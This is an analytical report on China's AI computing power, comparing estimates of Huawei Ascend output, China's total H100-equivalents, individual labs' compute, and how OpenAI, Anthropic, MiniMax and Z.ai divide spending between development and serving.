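The controls are weakest at the next step, packaging, which joins the logic dies and the memory on a shared base. China has large, experienced packaging firms, and the American rules don't cover most of the machines that align and bond dies. Huawei can also use packaging to improve its chips without better lithography, by putting more silicon into each one. It hopes to double the Ascend's performance with each of the next two generations, largely this way. From 2030 it plans to stack logic dies vertically as well, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to do this two years sooner and with denser dies.

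### How much Huawei can produce

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Several other estimates are similar or lower. SemiAnalysis gives only the number of chips, so the percentages for SemiAnalysis use Epoch AI's figures for the 910C's speed and Nvidia's output.

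| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million | just under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | about 0.5% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | about 4% |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | about 1% |
| Patel and colleagues, if HBM were unlimited | over 5 million | about 17% |

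The Institute for Progress's figure of 1 to 2 per cent compares all Chinese AI chips with all American ones.

McGuire's aggressive case has held up better than his median one. It assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which he described as double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both estimate about that number. His conclusion still holds with the higher number because Nvidia is growing so quickly that, even in the aggressive case, Huawei's share drops to 2 per cent in 2027.

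SemiAnalysis's figure of 5 million, the most optimistic in the table, is an estimate of what Chinese factories could make if they had as much HBM as they could use, not a forecast. SemiAnalysis used it to argue for keeping the controls on memory.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. By then Huawei would make around 1 million H100e a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million. This scenario leaves out the 950PR, which may also use only Chinese parts. Including it would raise the 2026 figure from about 0.5 per cent to about 2 per cent, though the 950PR has slow memory.

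Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. That much memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Extra memory does less over time to help Huawei catch up because Nvidia's chips are also improving. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, a gap of nearly 200 times in total computing power. Epoch AI expects the gap in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would leave a total gap of about 100 times. These projections depend on how quickly CXMT improves its yields and on specifications that Nvidia hasn't settled yet. They could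 be off by a lot, but even a large error would probably leave Nvidia ahead.

### Ninety per cent of the Chinese market

The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. These are shares of China's supply, while the 1 per cent figure is a comparison with Nvidia's output, so they don't necessarily conflict.

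If Huawei makes 1 million H100e in 2028 with 65 per cent of CXMT's HBM, as Epoch AI assumes, and other Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba use the rest equally well, China would make about 1.5 million H100e in total. If the US and Chinese governments allowed only 170,000 H100e of imports, Chinese companies would supply 90 per cent of their home market, and their output would equal about 1.5 per cent of Nvidia's.

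Domestic companies can therefore gain market share when imports fall, even if they make no more chips. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 had this effect in 2026. Market figures may also leave out smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad, and they are based on units or revenue rather than computing power. UBS's forecast is useful for judging who will sell chips in China, but it is weak evidence of whether Chinese labs will have enough of them.

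### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks with optical cables, whereas Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 chips in one rack. The CloudMatrix performs about 300,000 trillion operations per second, around 1.7 times as many as an Nvidia rack of GB200 chips. It uses nearly four times as much power, so each operation takes more than twice as much electricity. China can tolerate the higher consumption because it has plenty of electricity.

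The system has about 49 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold more than 30 copies of GLM-5, the Z.ai model from the first section. This helps with mixture-of-experts models because an operator can spread their blocks of parameters over many chips, so each chip stores and runs fewer of them.

But a larger system has more cables, switches and optical parts that can break, and Ascend chips exchange data with each other less than half as fast as Nvidia Blackwell chips do. Software has to assign work so that chips that exchange a lot of data are close together.

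This becomes harder in Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so data travelling between distant racks must share links. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how much this slows the system. Large systems also can't solve a shortage of chips. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 full-size SuperPoDs.

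### Good enough for serving, harder for training

Huawei's disadvantage is much smaller in serving users than in training. Generating text depends mainly on memory speed, and the 950DT's memory is slightly faster than the H100's. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, both chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. In Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's output measured by memory speed grows from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. The 950PR's memory is slow, but the chip can process users' prompts, which takes more arithmetic, while the 950DT generates the text.

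Faults also disrupt serving less than training. If a server breaks down, others can take over its users. In a big training run, one failed component can stop the entire job, according to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips. The lab then has to restart from its last saved copy.

If each chip, including its share of the cables, fails once every ten years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every nine hours. Matching that cluster's speed takes 20,000 Ascend 950s, which would have a failure about every four and a half hours even if their parts were equally reliable. New hardware is usually less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on recently introduced AI chips, reports thousands of wasted chip-hours a week, partly because existing alarm systems miss unfamiliar faults. Parts that slow down without failing are harder to find and can delay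 all the others for more than an hour.

Software also matters more in training than in serving. Serving runs a finished model over and over, so engineers can tune the code for that model. Researchers keep changing a model while they develop it, and each change may need new code that runs quickly and correctly on thousands of chips. Leading labs have tested Nvidia's CUDA software for years, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has had much less testing. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its peak speed is about 80 per cent of the H100's.

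### DeepSeek and Alibaba try it

In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. Industry sources blamed the failure on the Chinese chips' stability, connections and software, according to The Decoder.

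In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team led by Huawei had used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training, the later stage of training that refines an existing model, is much less demanding than building a flagship model from scratch. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training V4 models on Ascends, used the smaller version of V4 for its main training experiments.

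Reports about DeepSeek's next model, V5, don't quite agree:

- In early September, Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and had no plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026).
- Later that month, DeepSeek described joint work with Huawei on programming tools and a system of 128 Ascend 950s, as reported in Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026).
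- In early November, a Chinese newspaper reported that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, suggests that this would happen next year.
- Later in November, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on Ascends.

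DeepSeek may have changed its plans in the autumn, or it may have started with experiments and smaller runs before a main run in 2027. All of these reports except the one on programming tools rely on unnamed sources, and none shows that a large run has succeeded.

The number of chips might not limit DeepSeek. On paper, 160,000 Ascend 950DTs equal about 80,000 H100s and would finish the example training run in under two days, or in a week at a quarter of the assumed utilisation. But 160,000 is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so other labs would have to wait if DeepSeek got them all.

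Alibaba's Eddie Wu said on a call that the company is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, which its subsidiary T-Head designs. According to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026), he presented the move as a way to lower costs, and Alibaba's cloud platform also serves models on Chinese chips. Reports of the call don't specify whether T-Head's chips do all of the training or only some stages. Wu has a commercial interest in the claim because Alibaba also sells chips.

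The training probably uses T-Head's current chips, because the more powerful V900 won't go into mass production until 2027. Alibaba calls the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China and claims it is three times as fast as its predecessor, the M890. But Alibaba doesn't give an absolute speed or name the manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*. T-Head had shipped more than 560,000 chips to outside customers by May 2026, but analysts can't reliably convert that total into H100e without published speeds. To make more chips, T-Head will have to compete with Huawei for scarce memory.

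## How much compute China and its labs have in total

According to the most detailed public estimates, Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in early 2026 and perhaps 4.6 to 6 million by November. These totals include both chips in China and chips rented abroad. Individual Chinese labs have far less, and for most of them, nobody outside the company knows how much.

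### Counting the chips

The figure of 2.8 million comes from ChinaTalk, which published two estimates in April 2026 by analysts who compared numbers only after both had finished. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that had reached Chinese users through each channel:

| Channel | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
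| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

(The companion article gives Zakaria's total as about 2.7 million, but the parts add up to slightly over 2.8 million.)

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD have to publish accounts. H20s make up nearly half of that row. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because they are so slow at arithmetic. Huawei made 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese chips, and nine smaller designers made the rest, led by Alibaba's T-Head with about 70,000.

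The range for the total runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends. If the errors in the four rows were independent, they would partly cancel out and the 90 per cent range would be narrower. But most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling and rentals, and for both, Zakaria had to guess how much has gone undiscovered. News of the Supermicro case led him to raise his estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

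A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, so this equals 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit operations. As a rough check, that is close to Zakaria's count of 1.8 million without rentals. But the official figure would equal only 800,000 H100e if it is for 8-bit operations, and officials may not have counted smuggled chips.

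### Counting the work

Nick Corvino, another ChinaTalk analyst, estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and then how many chips that work requires. He concluded that serving all users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously.

The largest item is companies that build AI into their own software, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino based this estimate on an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used over a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used over 10 billion, which totals at least 290 trillion. He assumed that one H100e generates 0.8 million tokens an hour, so OpenAI would need 41,000 H100e for these customers. He then added a guess for other American providers and put Chinese demand at 40 per cent of the American total.

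Corvino estimates 30,000 H100e for recommendation systems in shopping and video apps, and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, the number he trusts least. He gives only about 1,000 H100e to the 300 million people who use AI casually. But he assumes each of them uses 1,000 tokens a day, which would take over 15,000 H100e at the compute per token he uses for companies. The lower figure looks like a mistake, unless he assumes much smaller models for casual users.

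The remaining steps turn the work into a stock of chips:

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Running continuously for inference | Sum of all workloads | 237,000 |
| Installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 0.55 | 431,000 |
| Installed for training | 298 million chip-hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Minimum stock | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| Total stock | 558,000 ÷ 0.20 | 2.8 million |

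Corvino divides by 0.55 because servers are partly idle at night and operators keep spare capacity for busy hours.

For training, he starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and adds half again, because he suspects that Chinese labs understate how much computing they use. He then scales this up to cover five major labs, ten mid-sized ones and five connected to the state or the military, and adds image, video and self-driving models, for a total of 298 million chip-hours a year. He assumes that each training chip runs for four months of the year at 80 per cent utilisation, or 2,336 hours.

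In the last step, Corvino multiplies the total by five. He assumes that only 20 per cent of the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, because the others are in transit, not yet installed, waiting for the next training run or held in reserve. He considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which gives a total of 5.6 million H100e at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

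### Whether the agreement means anything

The two totals are much closer than I would expect given how imprecise both methods are. Corvino notes that both may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

The final division also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino has already allowed for idle inference chips when he divides by 0.55, and for idle training chips when he assumes they work four months a year. If 20 per cent is the share of chips working at a given moment, he should divide only the chips that are working by it. Averaged over the year, these are 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training:

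271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

That is half of Zakaria's total.

If the 20 per cent instead means the share of chips that are installed and in service, nothing is counted twice, but the figure looks much too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, or 60 to 80 per cent, were operating at the end of 2025. With those shares, Corvino's minimum stock implies a total of only 700,000 to 930,000.

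Chinese companies also don't act as if four-fifths of their chips were idle. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the new American restrictions would slow the training of its Hunyuan models, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu said his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years, according to the Hindustan Times. Renting a million H100s for a year would cost $13 billion to $26 billion, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, which is a large expense for chips that are mostly unused.

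So Corvino has probably underestimated how much work Chinese chips do, then offset this by assuming that most of them are idle. His estimate is still useful as a lower bound, since China could hardly run its AI services on much less than half a million H100e. But it adds little support for 2.8 million over, say, 1.5 or 4 million. The case for 2.8 million depends almost entirely on Zakaria's count.

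Corvino's projections for the end of 2026 have the same weakness. If inference grew fivefold and the 20 per cent stayed fixed, China would need 11 million H100e, over half the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In practice, companies would use the idle chips first.

### Newer totals and where the chips come from

The Institute for Progress estimates China's compute at 4.6 million H100e in late 2026 and projects 8.8 million in 2027, according to a summary on the Russian technology site ServerNews. The institute made the projection before the November rule and expected rentals to supply 1.8 million of the growth. If rentals don't grow, the 2027 total would be about 7 million.

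Remote access provides nearly a quarter of the current supply and smuggling a further fifth, in the breakdown that the Hindustan Times took from the Institute for Progress. This seems to contradict Epoch AI, whose median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. Most of the disagreement comes from what each of them counts as China's compute. The rounded figures below are partly worked out from the published shares:

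| | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Institute for Progress, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | about 1.1 million | about 2.6 million |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | about 900,000 |
| Rented abroad | Not counted | about 1 million |
| Total | about 1.8 million | 4.6 million |
| Smuggled share | 37% | about 20% |

Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China. Adding a million rented H100 equivalents to its total would lower the smuggled share from 37 to 24 per cent, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of a fifth. The rest of the gap comes from the later date of the Institute's estimate, because Chinese factories probably added more computing power in 2026 than smugglers did.

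The rise from 2.8 to 4.6 million H100e within months is steep but plausible. Zakaria's total for legal imports and Chinese chips is 1.4 million, which is 1.2 million below the Institute for Progress's figure for the same group. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026. Other Chinese designers and a small number of H200s could supply much of the rest.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, uses a new model in which rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, down from over a third in April. It estimates rented clusters at roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies a total supply of around 6 million if that figure covers everything Chinese companies rent. Rentals therefore seem to have grown slightly, and their share fell because the rest of the count grew much more. Some of that change may come from the new model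 rather than new chips.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ for similar reasons. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled and rented chips. Zakaria's total, which includes both, was 14 per cent of the chips sold worldwide by then. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that about 10 per cent of AI compute had ended up in China since 2022, and 72 per cent in the United States.

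That last pair of figures gives the US about seven times as much compute as China. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. But ServerNews, summarising the Institute for Progress, gives 16 as the American lead in compute for *training*. That ratio is probably too high for total compute, because 16 times China's 4.6 million H100e is 74 million, which is probably more than exists worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world's stock would reach only about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026.

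### The forecast that H200s would dominate

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, not counting rentals, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60 per cent of this to come from legal H200s, about 25 per cent from Huawei's chips, and the rest from smuggling and from Ascends made illegally in foreign factories. The H200 share would amount to between 450,000 and 680,000 chips, depending on whether the H200 is compared with the B300 by 8-bit speed or by total processing performance (TPP).

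The American government did roughly what the forecast required when BIS approved 879,000 H200s and similar chips, but the Chinese government did not. Chinese customs agents were ordered to block H200s, according to the newsletter AI Central, and officials told companies to limit their Nvidia purchases to overseas operations. The American licences required the chips to stay in China, so companies could not satisfy both governments. In April Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

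Beijing later made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. But in August the market research firm TrendForce (2026) called successful shipments highly uncertain, and expected Chinese chips to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end market in 2026.

If about 100,000 H200s have arrived, they are only about a tenth of H200s and Huawei chips combined, and a smaller share once other Chinese chips and smuggled chips are included. Grunewald was also too pessimistic about Huawei. His 25 per cent corresponds to between 190,000 and 280,000 H100e, and Epoch AI expects more than three times that. He thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would hold Huawei back, but over 40 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate comes from the 950PR, which seems to use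 cheaper memory. The two errors partly cancel out, so his total may be about right.

The Institute for Progress counted 250,000 H200s made for China before Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. The H200s didn't arrive, but if Beijing let in that many, they would add about 5 per cent to China's 4.6 million H100e. The count also makes the report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong less plausible, unless Nvidia made many more afterwards.

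### What single labs have

Epoch AI's estimates for the American labs at the end of 2025 are much better than anything available for Chinese ones, though some of them still depend on guesswork. Epoch AI gives these medians and 90 per cent ranges:

| Lab | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power capacity the company disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
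| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | An OpenAI memo and known data centres |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its two main data centres |

OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI estimated how many chips that could power. This roughly fits reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic's figure relies partly on OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's computing power, although Epoch AI also knows of about 500,000 H100e at an Amazon campus that Anthropic uses. Neither company's figure includes the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers, which might add 25 per cent.

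Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100e, more than twice Zakaria's total for all of China. OpenAI used over 60 per cent as much as every Chinese company, university and government body combined. The labs have grown quickly since then, and some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks that would mean about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e and Anthropic nearly 5 million, so each would have about as much as China or more.

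Epoch AI's explorer includes no Chinese labs. Epoch AI (2026) attributes this mainly to its researchers' greater familiarity with the American industry. What is known about Chinese companies comes from reports about single sites and contracts:

| Company and site | Reported chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, rented from Oracle in South-East Asia | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 590,000 to 890,000 | Forecast for summer 2026 |
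| Huawei, Horinger in Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | Operating |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | about 80,000 | Planned |
| Meituan | 50,000 Chinese chips | 25,000 to 40,000 | Company's claim |
| Moonshot, Indonesia | Blackwells worth $150 million in rent | 5,700 to 11,400 for a year | Dropped |

The ByteDance figure is Grunewald's forecast, probably for the same site that Zakaria names as the biggest variable in his count of rentals, ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. If the cluster has grown as expected, it gives ByteDance about as much compute as Elon Musk's xAI had in total at the end of 2025, and more than half of what Zakaria thinks all Chinese companies rent. The cluster would also be far above the threshold in the November rule, so Oracle would need a licence from BIS to keep renting it out unless ByteDance uses it only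 for recommendations.

The other entries are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's computing power from satellite images, its cooling equipment and the chips available, and projects that it will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. TechNode reports that DeepSeek's planned chips would fill only part of a site the company hopes to expand to about a gigawatt, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on its cluster. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. The table's H100e range for Meituan assumes that its chips are about as fast as Huawei's.

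At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). If Lin was comparing with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, a typical Chinese lab would have between 17,000 and 174,000.

Lin knew Alibaba's resources firsthand but could only estimate OpenAI's, and researchers everywhere tend to think they have too few chips. Still, his range fits the specialist labs well. DeepSeek's planned site would give it about a twentieth of what OpenAI had a year earlier, and Moonshot's Indonesian contract was for less than a hundredth. The range fits ByteDance badly if the Oracle cluster is close to its expected size. The conglomerates are also believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so the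 gap between ByteDance and Moonshot may be as large as the one between OpenAI and ByteDance.

### From a national total to one cluster

No single lab can train a model on all of China's 4.6 million H100e, because they belong to many owners who use them for different things. Corvino's estimate alone includes 20 organisations that train large models. If these organisations shared Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e equally, and none were used for surveillance or video recommendations, each would have 140,000. Each would then have to divide its share between serving users and developing models, and across several sites.

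Labs also can't easily combine H20s, smuggled H100s and Ascends in one training run, because the chips are very different. Epoch AI noted in an older analysis that China's domestic chips are spread across many developers and often have defects, which makes large training runs harder but not impossible.

ChinaTalk's November article tries to allow for this by counting only the compute that Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models. Rented clusters make up a third of that compute, because rented chips are newer and grouped in larger numbers. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The newer view that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs is more convincing than Zakaria's view in April that slow connections would prevent it, because the heavy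 traffic in training stays inside the data centre.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas argues that China only needs to gather enough chips in one place for one lab to keep up, even if its total stays below America's. He estimates that by the end of 2025 the US would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. He counts chips regardless of speed, and many of China's are H20s, so his figure isn't comparable to the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million H100e. He thinks 4.6 million chips already allow China to build clusters of 100,000, and that it could go on to build clusters of 300,000 or 500,000.

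Harithas is right that the largest cluster matters more than the national total, and the Chinese government could in principle order companies to pool their chips. But those companies need the chips to run their businesses, and the number they would need to pool keeps rising. Harithas took 100,000 chips as the size of the leading American runs. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. That puts Colossus 2 at about 1.2 million H100e. China would need about 2.3 million Ascend 950DTs to match it, roughly seven times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

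## How US and Chinese labs divide their compute

Two of China's specialist labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their 2025 compute budgets on development, about 80 per cent at MiniMax and 95 per cent at Z.ai. The share was about 50 per cent at OpenAI and 60 per cent at Anthropic. These are shares of spending, because no available figures show how many chips each task uses. The figures come from share-offering documents and press reports.

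| Lab and period | Development | Serving | Development share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Investor documents, partly projections |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | at most $1.1 billion | at least 51% | Share-offering document |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports |
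| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% | Share-offering document |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Share-offering document |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Share-offering document |

### OpenAI

The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents that it gave to investors that September and that journalists later saw. The company expected to spend $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. But it was spreading its research costs over several years, so the $1 billion was only part of what it actually spent on research in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI spread these costs over two years, and therefore doubles the figure:

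(3 + 2) ÷ (3 + 2 + 1.8) = 74 per cent

The result doesn't depend much on this assumption. Without the doubling, the development share would be 69 per cent, and with three years instead of two it would be 77 per cent.

An earlier estimate, in *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, was that OpenAI would likely spend about $4 billion on inference and $3 billion on training in 2024, which would make the development share only 43 per cent. The $4 billion figure came from a person familiar with the chips OpenAI used for inference. Epoch AI's lower figure of $1.8 billion fits the company's finances better, because it would leave a plausible margin of 50 per cent on revenue of about $3.7 billion. The higher figure is still possible, because OpenAI was losing a lot of money and many ChatGPT users pay nothing.

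OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that this was split roughly equally between development and serving users. Development spending grew by about 60 per cent that year, while serving costs grew to four and a half times their 2024 level.

These figures leave out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft products, because OpenAI didn't pay for them. Epoch AI estimates that including them could increase OpenAI's compute by up to 25 per cent. If the increase were the full 25 per cent and all of it counted as serving, OpenAI's development share in 2025 would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. Anthropic's figures already include the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models, because Anthropic pays for them. A fair comparison would therefore use a share between 40 and 50 per cent for OpenAI.

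For 2026, there is a figure for OpenAI's total compute spending but no breakdown between training and serving users. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to Epoch AI. In early December, The Information reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash during the year. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) attributes this to the cost of both training and running its models, without separating them. OpenAI has confidentially filed for a share offering, so a breakdown may not be available until it publishes the documents.

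### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in October 2026, is the best source on any American lab. A company must file this document before it sells shares to the American public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, which makes it more reliable than leaked figures.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The filing doesn't give the split directly, so the article subtracts the cost of serving users from the total of $8.95 billion. Running Claude models cost $2.38 billion for paying customers and at most $640 million for free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion.

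Internal use belongs in that figure for accounting purposes, but it complicates the comparison. Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily, and it wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The cost of running Claude to write code for an Anthropic engineer counts as development, even though the chips do the same work when a customer uses Claude to write code.

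The same subtraction gives a development share of 51 per cent for the first half of 2025, so the share rose by 15 percentage points in a year while revenue grew 14-fold. This was possible because serving costs grew only 2.3-fold. Anthropic buys its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged in 2026 it couldn't add chips as fast as customers arrived, and instead earned much more from each dollar of compute. The company says demand consistently exceeded its compute, so it could presumably have sold more of its capacity, but it kept two-thirds for other work.

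Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's training and serving costs for 2025 before the filing, using reports in The Information. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training. Epoch AI worked out serving costs of $2.7 billion from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin (the share of revenue left after serving costs) of 40 per cent, which brought the total to $6.8 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives the actual total as $7.33 billion, so the estimate was about 7 per cent too low. That is fairly accurate for leaked numbers, and is a reason to take similar reports about OpenAI fairly seriously.

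### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax's split is easier to interpret than Z.ai's because MiniMax rents all its development compute. The $142 million therefore covers all the compute it used for development from January to September 2025. MiniMax spent $38 million on serving users in the same months.

Z.ai's 95 per cent figure needs more caution because much of the serving happens on customers' chips. The company mainly sells models that customers install on their own servers. These sales brought in 533.9 million yuan in 2025, compared with 190.4 million yuan from its cloud service, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. Customers who run the models themselves pay for the chips and electricity, so Z.ai's accounts don't include those costs.

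The cloud business brought in 26 per cent of revenue. If each yuan of revenue requires the same serving compute wherever the model runs, total serving would cost about $34 million instead of $9 million, and the development share would fall to 84 per cent. This correction is rough, and the real one could be larger or smaller, since customers who buy their own servers may run the model much more or less than cloud customers do.

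Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's published figure for development compute covers only fees paid to other companies. Z.ai also owns and leases some servers, and counting them would raise the figure, though probably not by much.

Z.ai's costs shifted towards serving during 2025. Its research and development expenses rose by 44.9 per cent to 3.18 billion yuan, partly because it paid more for computing and partly because it hired more people, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). The investment site Longport reports that cost of sales, which includes serving, rose by 213.3 per cent to 428 million yuan. Working backwards from these growth rates gives the earlier year:

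| Z.ai, all costs including staff | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (million yuan) | about 2,190 | 3,180 |
| Cost of sales (million yuan) | about 137 | 428 |
| Research and development share of the two | 94% | 88% |

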